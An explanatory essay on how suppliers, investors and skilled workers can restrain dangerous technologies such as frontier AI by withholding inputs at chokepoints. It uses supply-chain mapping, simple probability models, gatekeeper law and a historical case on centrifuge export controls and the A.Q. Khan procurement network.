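# Governance nodes in technology value chains: whether suppliers, investors and skilled workers can restrain dangerous technologies

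## The claim that one refusal can stop a technology

Governance nodes are the participants in a technology's value chain whose decisions to provide or withhold an input can change what gets built. A value chain is all the steps and inputs a technology needs, from raw materials to finished product, and the parties who provide them. The inputs for a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) include chips, the machines that make the chips, data centres, electricity, money, and people who know how to train such a system, and no single organisation provides them all.

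Governments usually restrain dangerous technologies by forbidding or licensing them. Builders also depend on other parties, though, and those parties can turn them down. The argument that a single refusal could stop a technology runs as follows:

1. A complex technology needs many inputs.
2. Different parties hold those inputs.
3. The builder cannot replace some of the inputs, or cannot replace them quickly.
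4. So a party that holds one of these can halt the work by withholding it, even if everyone else wants the work to go on.

Few dispute that modern technologies need inputs from many parties, but whether one refusal can stop a technology depends on how hard the refused input is to replace. A builder that is refused an input will try to substitute for it by finding another source, making it in-house or switching to a method that doesn't need it. The refusal achieves little if substitution takes a month, but if it takes ten years, the input's holder occupies a chokepoint, a node with so few alternatives that its refusal blocks or seriously delays everyone who depends on it.

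The argument appeals to people worried about dangerous technologies because it requires so little agreement. A pact among all the builders of a technology can fail if one of them defects, whereas a refusal at a chokepoint needs only the party that controls it. But that party has to be willing to refuse, and to keep refusing as the lost sales mount up. An input without substitutes is usually very profitable, so the party best placed to refuse may also have the most to lose by it.

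### Who can refuse

Suppliers, investors and skilled workers all hold inputs of this sort. Suppliers provide materials, machines and services. Investors provide money, and they withhold it through exclusion, a policy of not holding or financing companies that make a given product. An investor that sells its existing holdings for this reason divests. Skilled workers provide labour and knowledge. They can decline a project, resign, withhold results or join a moratorium, an agreed pause on a line of research for a fixed time or until conditions are met.

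Leung (2019), in *Learning from the history of strategic politics in emerging technologies*, uses a slightly different model of how strategic general-purpose technologies develop. Its three actors are the state, firms and researchers, each with its own goals and resources. The state belongs in any such account, but in a value chain it often acts through other actors. A government that wants to keep a machine from a rival may not make the machine itself, so it orders the company that does to stop selling it. The company's refusal is then compelled. A typical instrument for this is the export control, a law that forbids selling listed goods or knowledge abroad without a licence. A refusal is voluntary when the holder makes the choice itself.

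Whether a refusal is voluntary or legally required affects how long it lasts. A company that refuses voluntarily can change its mind when its managers, owners or finances change. If the law requires the refusal, the company can't simply reverse it, but the refusal then depends on government policy, and the company has a strong incentive to lobby against the rule or design products that fall just outside it.

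### One company in each layer

In *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a short essay for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger imagined a simplified AI industry of exactly five companies. One produces GPUs, the processors on which developers train AI models, and another writes and maintains operating systems. A third collects training data, a fourth trains base models, and a fifth fine-tunes those models, training them further for particular uses.

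Suppose the only GPU company decides that AI systems are becoming frightening and stops selling. The company that trains base models then can't buy GPUs elsewhere. If there were two GPU makers, it could order from the other one. This is why Heninger favours concentration within each layer, which economists call horizontal integration.

Between layers, he wants the companies to stay separate. If one company bought all five, it would have no competitors to race against, which would make caution easier. But everything would then depend on its judgement, because it would supply its own chips and data and nobody could withhold them. If the five stay separate, any one of them can slow the work by being cautious. He therefore concludes that slowing AI is easiest when its companies are horizontally but not vertically integrated.

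Heninger does not think that any of the five could completely stop AI. Progress can come in several ways, and an industry short of one input can rely more on others. Developers with too few GPUs could look for training methods that need fewer of them. So even in a structure chosen to favour refusal, he expects only delay and difficulty, and some companies are better placed to cause it than others. Competition law also discourages that structure, because antitrust rules, he says, generally treat vertical mergers as acceptable and horizontal ones as a problem. He thinks this is right where faster progress is plainly good, but should be reversed for a technology that might threaten human survival.

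Real industries are also more complicated than a chain of five stages. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which traces links between AI organisations from public data, describes the industry as a network rather than a chain or a tree. In a network, companies may be able to get around a refusal that would cut off everything below it in a chain. The paper also draws on economic work which finds that companies in control of scarce resources at the top can set prices and indirectly control risks further down, which gives them influence without refusing anyone outright.

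Restraint therefore includes more than stopping a technology, and the GPU company in the AI Impacts example could achieve any form of it. If nobody else can make GPUs and no other method works, its refusal stops the technology. If its customers need four years to build their own factories, the refusal delays the technology by four years. If they can use a larger number of worse chips instead, the technology becomes more expensive. If the company keeps selling, but only to customers who accept safety tests or inspections, the technology gets built under those conditions. In this last case the company hasn't refused anyone yet, but the conditions hold only as long as customers believe it would.

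### Whether everything that can be built will be

Many people suspect that such restraint merely postpones the inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave that suspicion a careful form in *The Future of Humanity*. His "technological completion conjecture" is that, unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

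Retellings often omit part of Bostrom's conjecture. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* entry keeps the condition about continued effort but extends the claim to every physically possible technological capability. Bostrom's version concerns important basic capabilities and does not imply that anyone will build a particular machine.

He argues that research priorities affect when a capability arrives but have little effect on whether it does. If science in general keeps going, researchers will either reach a neglected capability by an indirect route or improve their instruments and understanding until the direct route takes only a tiny effort. Applied to refusals, this implies that people will eventually find a substitute for whatever is withheld, though it may take a very long time.

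Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanently successful refusal would be an example of the second case, so the conjecture cannot be used as independent proof that no refusal will last. He also distinguishes having a capability from using it, and accepts that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws in force when they do. Someone who accepts the conjecture could therefore still place great importance on a refusal that delays a technology by twenty years, if a defence or a treaty arrives in the meantime.

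Matthijs Maas answered the pessimists with historical examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He used "restraint" more narrowly than above, to mean a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. In his candidate cases, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered, and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early attempt at something like the internet.

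Maas suspects that any such list is too short. People remember the weapons that appeared and the arms control that failed, while proposals that nobody built get little mention, if anyone recorded them at all. Sponsors may also have dropped a technology because of its risks, a treaty or public pressure, but in hindsight it is easy to assume that it would never have worked and that they knew this.

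Maas's collection is good evidence that technologies thought inevitable can go unbuilt. It is weaker evidence that governance nodes can stop a technology, since in most of the examples a government gave up its own project without being forced to by an outside supplier or funder. Mechanised sawmills in England are a closer example, because inventors and investors avoided them for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. Some of the delays involved no decision. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity. Maas says that motives are hard to recover and that real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion seems to explain only a few cases. He is also cautious about AI, because past restraint was helped by long development paths without profitable products, control by a single institution,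 or public aversion, and he finds these features weak or missing in AI.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, also of AI Impacts, disputed the idea that economic pressure makes technologies unstoppable. She observed that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies open to it, and that it holds back even valuable ones out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples include human cloning, geoengineering, the moratorium that early recombinant DNA researchers organised, and vaccines against strep A. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

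Grace also cites a case in which nobody was trying to slow the technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. The case partly supports her inference, but penicillin had no rich and impatient buyer in the 1930s, whereas a supplier who refuses to sell an important input usually faces one.

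Grace's stronger objection to the completion conjecture, or at least to the lesson people draw from it, is that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. She uses "slowing AI" to include lowering the general pace, moving effort to less risky work, and halting certain kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. She names researchers, funders and hardware manufacturers among those who could stop pushing AI forward. Her list of ways to reduce the supply of compute, the hardware and processing used to train and run AI systems, also includes sellers' choices.

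She reports the writer Scott Alexander's objection that pressure to slow down will mostly hold back the friendliest and most careful developers, and reckless ones will develop the technology first. How far this applies depends on the node. A chip maker that refuses every customer gives careless developers no advantage, but workers who resign from the only laboratory that listens to them might give them one.

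### States and national advantage

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" for the way states use central positions in global networks to coerce others. Networks of finance, data and trade tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone gains by connecting where others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. States have used SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, in both ways. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury compelled it to provide financial data in secret, and in 2012 American and European pressure forced it to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. States usually take such measures for national advantage,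 denying a technology to their rivals while keeping it for themselves. A refusal on grounds of safety would have to reach the state's own developers as well. The two aims can overlap, as they did over Iran, where the purpose was to counter a nuclear programme. Over time, however, using a chokepoint for advantage may make it unavailable for safety, because states that fear being cut off look for substitutes. Russia explored other payment systems after threats to exclude it from SWIFT, and the United States, Japan and the European Union began to seek other sources of rare earths after 2010, when China was accused of halting exports to Japan.

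### Where the term comes from

The word "node" entered discussions of governance by more than one route. Shearing and Wood (2003), in *Nodal Governance, Democracy, and the New ‘Denizens’*, proposed "nodal governance" as a concept for understanding recent changes in how societies govern themselves. Scott Burris, Peter Drahos and Clifford Shearing developed the idea in 2005. Holley and Shearing, in *A nodal perspective of governance*, credit that work with observing that some nodes operate in relative isolation and that others wield power by regulating other nodes. Much of this research belongs to criminology, where scholars had long noticed that private bodies keep order alongside the police. Its governing nodes are organisational sites where people try "to intentionally shape the flow of events". This category is much broader than the nodes in a value chain, since it would include a residents'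 association that organises patrols but controls no input that a technology's builders need.

Writers on AI often use "node" to mean an input rather than the company that holds it. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary from the research organisation GovAI, describes compute as "a particularly promising node for AI governance", and others have discussed compute as a "governance node" through which to monitor, restrict or promote access. It is unclear whether these writers took the word from the criminologists, since both groups could have taken it from the ordinary vocabulary of networks.

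An objection from the older debate also applies here. Holley and Shearing discuss critics who complain that nodal thinking treats the state as one node among many and cedes influence to "nodes of uncertain legitimacy". A chip company or a pension fund may be right about the danger of a technology, but no electorate chose it to decide, and it could use the same power to refuse for bad reasons. Returning the decision to governments does not solve the problem, because they can misuse this power too. GovAI warns that control over compute can serve safety but can equally infringe civil liberties or entrench authoritarian regimes.

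## How critical nodes are identified and what a refusal can achieve

To find out which parties could stop a technology, an analyst starts with the finished product and works backwards, asking what it needs, who provides each input, and what those providers need in turn. The answers form a dependency graph, in which arrows run from each input to the things people make with it. The graph has to distinguish between inputs that are all required and alternative suppliers of the same input. For example, a machine may need both a motor and a sensor, but only one company has to supply the motor.

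The analyst then counts the independent sources of each input. Two subsidiaries of one group count as a single source, because one board can tell both to stop. Some inputs have no source that could refuse. For example, a developer that has released software for anyone to download can't take the copies back.

The analyst then estimates how long the builder would need to replace each input, and finally looks for the smallest set of parties whose joint refusal would cut every route to the product. Reliability engineers, who study how combinations of failures bring down a system, call any set that cuts every route a cut set.

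Suppose four companies make a machine's motor and three make its sensor. Every sensor contains a special crystal, and only two companies, A and B, grow it. The four motor makers could stop the machine together, and so could the three sensor makers, but the smallest cut set is A and B. If B goes bankrupt, A can stop the machine alone, although the builder still sees three competing sensor makers and may never have heard of A. If an engineer then finds a way to replace the sensor with a camera from company C, A can stop the machine only if C refuses too.

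A larger cut set can be more likely to refuse than the smallest one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a monopolist would refuse, and a 20% chance that each of the two makers of another input would. If the two makers decide independently, there is a 4% chance that both refuse, so restraint is more likely to come from them than from the monopolist.

A count of sources also leaves out how good the alternatives are. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), written for the Tony Blair Institute, scores a country's exposure on four separate scales: whether equivalent alternatives exist, how long replacement would take, how concentrated the supply is, and what switching would cost. It keeps the scales separate because the scores can diverge. A company that dominates a market may still be easy to replace, while an input with many makers may be irreplaceable in practice because of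 a technical standard. In Britain, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft take 70 to 80% of the revenue from cloud infrastructure. No other provider offers comparable scale, and fewer than 1% of customers switch in a year.

Sim and his co-authors wrote for governments that fear losing access to something, but a party considering refusal can use the same scores. Governments are also likely to act on a chokepoint once they have found it. Pisa, Vierhout and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs in *Getting a grip on control points*. They define a control point as a unique and influential business activity on which other parties in a network depend heavily, and they advise governments to build their own control points and dismantle those that stand in their way. A supplier at a well-known chokepoint should therefore expect governments to pay for substitutes.

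### A map of the AI industry

Drawing a dependency graph by hand is slow. For *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) profiled 25 leading AI companies and examined all 300 possible pairs. He found many partnerships between AI laboratories and cloud companies, which he tentatively attributed to the laboratories' need to secure compute for large training runs.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* automated the work, starting with 36 companies and institutes that develop large AI models. For each one, software searched Google for news of deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and collected over 13,000 documents in total. A language model read each document twice and recorded who supplied, funded, owned or worked with whom. Merging duplicate names and dropping unclear relationships and rarely mentioned organisations left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers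 checked a random sample of 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in full, found one with the wrong status, and could not check the sources of the other four.

Google has the most links in the network, followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. But counting links favours companies that do business with many others, so the team also used SpringRank, which scores organisations by how far upstream they are. When they applied it to supply relationships, the chip manufacturer TSMC came first, although it is not among the fifteen organisations with the most links.

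The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the participants' squared shares. Dividing one by the index gives the number of equally sized participants that would produce the same score. This number was about 18 for compute and hardware, 28 for models, 38 for data and 83 for investment. These are shares of recorded relationships, and the researchers expect that shares of revenue would show more concentration.

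To find chokepoints, they used an algorithm that sorts organisations into communities with many links in common. They then counted how many of each organisation's neighbours belonged to other communities, reasoning that the network is sensitive to the failure of an organisation that connects many communities. Google came first overall and NVIDIA first in compute, with 165 such neighbours. TSMC had only 27, fewer than Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Intel or OpenAI.

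TSMC scores low because the measure counts customers without considering whether they could go elsewhere, so a manufacturer with a few captive customers ranks below a company with hundreds who could switch. The links also don't record which suppliers could replace each other, and finding a cut set requires adding that information. The team began with model developers and relied on public, mostly English-language documents, so the map is less detailed further from those developers and leaves out confidential deals.

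The map is still useful as a list of candidates, and it shows that the same companies often hold different inputs. It links Microsoft to OpenAI through investment in all 48 months and through supply in 39, so Microsoft could withhold both money and computing. Investment can also make refusal less likely, because a supplier that owns part of its customer, or of its customer's customer, would lose sales and some of the value of its stake. ASML, which makes machines for producing chips, put €1.3 billion into the French AI developer Mistral for a stake of about 11%.

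### Compute, talent and capital

An input may be essential and still be hard to withhold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is unusually suitable for governance because it has four properties:

- **Detectability.** Training a frontier system takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in large data centres. Sastry and colleagues calculated that one cluster of 20,000 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, however, and finding one doesn't reveal what its owner is training there.
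- **Excludability.** Whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Published data and algorithms are different because people can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second.
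- **Concentrated supply.** A few companies dominate several steps in the production of advanced chips, and new competitors would find it hard to enter quickly.

Sastry and colleagues also scored the other inputs to AI on these properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
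| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Talent scores worst on quantifiability. Citation counts, for example, vary between fields and favour older researchers. Privacy and the freedoms of association and thought would also limit a government's control over talent, and Sastry and colleagues regard these limits as rightful.

But they had policymakers in mind, who need to observe and control inputs that belong to other people. Workers who refuse are withholding something of their own, and they don't need to measure talent to do so. In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues call talent a possible means of governance, even if it isn't the best target, and cite a 2019 survey in which a considerable number of AI researchers said they would probably take part in workplace protests over projects they objected to. Excludability limits such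 workers, because a researcher who resigns takes her skill with her but leaves behind her code, her notes and the colleagues she trained.

Sastry and colleagues don't score capital. By the same tests it is highly quantifiable, since everyone measures it in money, and fairly detectable, because companies announce most large investments, though private deals can stay hidden. Its weakness is that a company refused by one investor can use another's money in exactly the same way, and supply is spread widely, as the figure of 83 for investment suggests. However, that figure counts investments regardless of size. Capital comes closest to being a chokepoint where the sums are largest, because a laboratory that needs $50 billion can approach very few investors, while a start-up that needs $5 million can approach thousands.

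### The chance that somebody refuses

A simple model shows how much the number of sources matters. Suppose that a technology needs several inputs, that input *i* has *mᵢ* sources, and that each source refuses independently with probability *p*. The builder loses the input only if all its sources refuse, which happens with probability *p* to the power *mᵢ*. The work continues only if the builder keeps every input, so the chance of a stop is

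P(stop) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − p^mᵢ)

where ∏ means that the terms for all the inputs are multiplied together.

Suppose a builder needs five inputs and each source has a 10% chance of refusing. If each input has one source, the chance that all five sources keep supplying is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so the chance that a refusal stops the builder is 41%. If each input has three sources, the builder loses an input only if all three refuse, a chance of one in a thousand, and the chance of a stop falls to 0.5%. If four of the inputs have three sources and one has a single source, the chance of a stop is 10.4%. Nearly all of this comes from the single source, so the builder gains little by finding more suppliers for the other four inputs.

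The sources may also all refuse for the same reason, such as a law that forbids the sale or a professional norm against the work. If there is a 5% chance of this, and the sources otherwise decide independently as before, the chance of a stop with three sources for each input becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 5.5%.

| Sources | Independent refusals | With a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One for each input | 41% | 44% |
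| Three for each input | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| One for one input, three for the other four | 10.4% | 14.8% |

A shared reason to refuse, such as a law or norm, raises the chance of stopping a technology elevenfold when each input has three sources, but barely changes it when each has only one. Laws and norms therefore matter most in competitive markets, where separate refusals on grounds of conscience would hardly ever stop the technology.

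Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. One is that sources decide independently. Even without a law, they don't, because each can see what the others do. If two of an input's three suppliers refuse, the third can charge more, which may lower its chance of refusing from 10% to, say, 2%. The chance of losing the input then drops from one in a thousand to one in five thousand. The first refusals could also make the last supplier more likely to refuse, if they persuade it that the technology is dangerous or that selling will damage its reputation.

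*p* is also unlikely to be the same for everyone. A monopolist often has the most to lose by refusing, so the 41% may be too high in the very case where the model makes refusal look most powerful. The model further assumes that any one remaining supplier can meet all of the builder's demand. A small supplier may need years to expand, so refusals by the others could leave the builder short of the input without cutting it off completely.

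The largest simplification is to treat every stop as permanent.

### From a refusal to a delay

If a builder has no stock of an input, a refusal halts the work until the builder has replaced it. If it has some, the work can continue until the stock runs out:

Delay = replacement time − time the stockpile lasts

A refusal causes no delay if the builder's stock lasts at least as long as replacement takes. If replacement takes 36 months and the stock lasts six, the delay is 30 months. If the refuser gives in after a year, the delay is only six months, because the stock covers the first six.

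Warning shortens the delay as well. If the same builder learns of the refusal a year ahead, it can start on the replacement at once and buy another six months' supply before sales stop. When the refusal begins, 24 months of replacement work remain and the stock will last for 12, so the delay falls from 30 months to 12. Suppliers that threaten for a long time before they act lose much of their power to cause delay, although a threat can win concessions without any refusal.

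The form a stockpile takes depends on the input. Materials run out as the builder uses them, but machines that a supplier has already sold keep working until they wear out or need parts. Companies hold capital as cash, which they can spend until it runs out. Labour cannot be stored, but written procedures and trained colleagues can keep a project going for some time after its leading researchers leave.

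Replacement time is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Sim and colleagues rate it on a five-point scale, from a few weeks to many years or a replacement that may be impossible. Their estimates include the time needed to expand production and to test and approve a new source, but leave out delays caused by money problems and contracts. They assume that the builder has enough resources, so a poorer builder would take longer. An estimate can be much too long if a new method makes the input unnecessary, and new methods are hard to foresee.

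### When to rely on gatekeepers

Lawyers have a related problem. Companies that commit fraud often need help from accountants, lawyers or bankers, who could prevent it by refusing. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such people liable for misconduct that they neither started nor chiefly profited from. He concluded that relying on them is likely to work under four conditions:

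1. The misconduct is serious, and penalties that the state can realistically impose on the wrongdoers don't deter it.
2. The gatekeepers don't already have enough private reason to prevent it, such as concern for their reputations.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can lead the gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

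A technology's suppliers, investors and workers don't often meet all of these requirements. The requirement about market alternatives tests whether a candidate is a chokepoint. A bank's refusal, for example, achieves little if the client can hire another bank. The requirement about detection rules out other candidates. A monopolist that sells a material with thousands of ordinary uses could stop a dangerous project if it knew which customer was running it, but finding out might cost more than the material is worth. Laboratory staff often have the opposite problem, since they know exactly what the project is but their employer can replace them.

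Kraakman's second condition concerns liability, so it matters only to someone deciding whether to compel a refusal. If gatekeepers already refuse for their own reasons, a legal duty adds little but expense. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that any such duty makes sense only if, combined with penalties on the individuals and companies responsible, it deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than other arrangements. The paper considers this very hard to show.

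Most deals also have several gatekeepers. A paper summarised on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010) describes them as an interacting web of protection and rejects the idea that each can deter wrongdoing independently. Gatekeepers may provide more protection together than separately if they share what they know. But if bankers and lawyers each assume the other has checked, the two together may provide less protection than one careful gatekeeper. The suppliers and investors behind a dangerous technology could make the same mistake.

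Lawyers also have an easier task than suppliers, because fraud is illegal and a gatekeeper only has to recognise it. A company deciding whether to supply a lawful but possibly dangerous project has to judge the danger for itself, and it may judge badly.

### Vetoes on harmless projects

The main objection to relying on refusals is that they also stop good projects. If five companies each control an essential input, any one of them can stop a project that needs all five.

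*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a closely related problem. Several people all want what is best for the group, and each can take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on her own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best, because one person is enough, and the person who most overestimates the action's value may think it is a good idea even when it is a bad one. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

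When several people each hold a veto, the one who most overestimates the danger decides. Suppose a project is harmless and each of five veto holders, judging independently, has a 10% chance of mistaking it for dangerous and refusing. The chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks the project is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This is the same calculation as before, because the model includes only the chance of refusing, not whether the refusal is justified.

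The result therefore depends on how much more often the holders refuse dangerous projects than harmless ones. Suppose each holder refuses a dangerous project half the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. Then 97% of dangerous projects will be refused by at least one holder. If five projects in every hundred are dangerous, the holders will on average stop nearly all five, but also about 39 of the 95 harmless ones.

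Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. The EA Forum's entry on the curse suggests that the group adopt a decision procedure, deliberate before anyone acts, or follow a norm of deferring to the other members' beliefs or actions. A holder could also treat the others' willingness to supply as evidence. If four well-informed companies have examined a project and decided to sell, the fifth should ask whether it knows something they don't. Their willingness is weaker evidence if all four would make a lot of money from the sale.

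Suppose the five holders agree to refuse only when at least three of them think they should. With the same probabilities, they block fewer than 1% of harmless projects, but they stop only half of the dangerous ones, down from 97%. A majority rule also means that a single party can no longer act without the others' agreement, which was the appeal of chokepoints. Aguirre notes that coordination on industry standards might help governance but raise antitrust concerns about collusion, and an agreement among suppliers about whom to refuse could raise the same concerns.

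Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the historical record doesn't clearly support conformity, and the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. People who acted against the consensus of their time were sometimes right, and this applies to lone refusers as much as to lone innovators.

How much weight the objection deserves also depends on the harm done by mistakes. A mistaken refusal often causes only a delay, because the builder can find a substitute or persuade the refuser to reconsider, whereas a mistaken sale may help to release something that nobody can recall. When the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible, it can be worth blocking many harmless projects to stop one dangerous one. But delay can also do harm, as Grace's example of the strep A vaccines showed. A holder that ignores what people lose by waiting will refuse too often.

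### Five questions for each case

Nobody can measure *p* for a company that has never faced the choice, so actual refusals are the best evidence about when holders refuse and what follows. Five questions make very different cases comparable:

1. **How essential was the input?** If the builder could do without it or use a different method, the number of sources hardly matters.
2. **How many sources did it have?** Only independent sources count, including those further upstream.
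3. **How long did replacement take?** Subtracting the time that stocks lasted gives the delay.
4. **What made the holder refuse, and did it hold out?** The reason may have been conscience, reputation, money or law, and each of these can weaken or change.
5. **What happened to the technology?** It may have stopped, arrived late, cost more, gone ahead under conditions or continued as if nobody had refused.

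## Uranium centrifuges: suppliers under export control

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Most enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges, and the same kind of plant also makes fuel for power stations.

Governments have tried to restrict centrifuge sales for over seventy years. In 1954 the United States prohibited a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to documents released by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The machines would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, but the State Department considered the sale to be against American interests. Most suppliers that have refused to sell centrifuges have, like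 this company, been compelled to do so.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the agency existed. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, told the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

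The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 already obliged its members to require safeguards on nuclear exports, but France, a major supplier, had refused to sign it. *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014) shows that American officials worried other suppliers would ignore any restrictions if France could undercut them. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join a new group without France. Kissinger persuaded France to join by promising that the group would act only by consensus. In 1975 the United States, France, Japan, West Germany, Canada, Britain and the Soviet Union began the London meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

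Several members wanted to supply only countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, but the group had promised to act by consensus and France would not agree. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to trace how this dispute, together with the Carter administration's preoccupation with reprocessing, halted the group's work. The group published guidelines in 1978, with a "trigger list" of specially designed nuclear goods that members would export only under safeguards, and then held no full meeting until 1991. It had not agreed on any controls for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

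The Nuclear Suppliers Group resumed meeting mainly because of Iraq, whose secret weapons programme was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. France was by then ready to join the NPT. In 1992 the group began requiring states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities as a condition of new supply, and it adopted a second control list, for dual-use goods.

The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) contains the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own description of its export controls. A company applies to its own government for a licence to export a listed item. For goods on the trigger list, the government must obtain formal assurances from the buyer's government and satisfy itself that the sale won't contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. A government that refuses a licence for dual-use goods notifies the other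 members, who have agreed not to approve such a sale without consulting it first. A "catch-all" provision, added to the guidelines in 2004, lets governments stop the export of unlisted goods that may be meant for a weapons programme.

The group never votes on licences, and its guidelines aren't legally binding. Each member applies them through its own laws. The duty to consult is meant to stop a buyer refused by one member from placing the same order with another.

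### Khan's purchases for Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan learned about centrifuges in the Netherlands while working for the European enrichment consortium URENCO. According to Stewart, he gave Pakistan URENCO's designs in 1974 and went home in 1975 to run its centrifuge programme.

Pakistan was also trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but the French government cancelled the sale in 1977 under American pressure. Refusal was comparatively easy to enforce because a reprocessing plant is large and has few possible sellers, but Pakistan was already pursuing its other route to a bomb.

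Centrifuges were much harder to withhold. Khan's buyers ordered components separately, using contacts among URENCO's suppliers, and concentrated on dual-use goods that the trigger list didn't cover. A 2007 dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, described a purchasing network of embassies, front companies and false customers that paid whatever a deal required. According to a review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the dossier blamed weak export controls and the fatalism of Western suppliers, many of whom reasoned, "If we do not do it, others will." Henk Slebos, a Dutch supplier and lifelong friend of Khan's, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies.

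Even if Slebos exaggerated, his claim suggests that the fatalists were right about their competitors. A firm that turned Khan away would have lost the order without stopping the programme. But every firm could use this excuse, and each one that sold to him because of it made it more accurate for the rest.

In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy a kind of industrial electrical equipment, and worked out that Pakistan was building centrifuges. Selling the equipment was legal, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group soon stopped meeting, so Britain asked manufacturers to stop supplying Pakistan while it looked for a legal remedy. One trade official worried that an export control would harm ordinary exports, but by October 1978 he had accepted that it was the only practicable way to prevent the sale.

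Britain then approached five countries that it believed made the equipment and six others that it thought might. It did not approach the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Moscow would exploit the matter politically. It also did not approach several other states that could have made the equipment. Pakistan had working centrifuges by the end of that year. It had already obtained much of what it needed when the refusal came, so the refusal could cause little delay.

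Stewart thinks the group would probably have become the main place for coordinating controls on such goods if it had kept meeting. Instead, countries added these controls one at a time during the 1980s. The congressional testimony *Nuclear Black Markets* lists Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Brazil, India and South Africa as countries that had trouble buying complete nuclear facilities and then bought the contents piece by piece.

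### From buyer to seller

Khan later turned his purchasing network into a sales network. His customers were Iran, North Korea and Libya, and he offered information to Iraq in 1990, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran*. Many of his European and South African associates stayed with him because exporting paid much better than buying for Pakistan, according to the IISS dossier, as quoted by the Independent Institute. Supplier governments now faced a competitor outside their group whose technology had come from their own companies.

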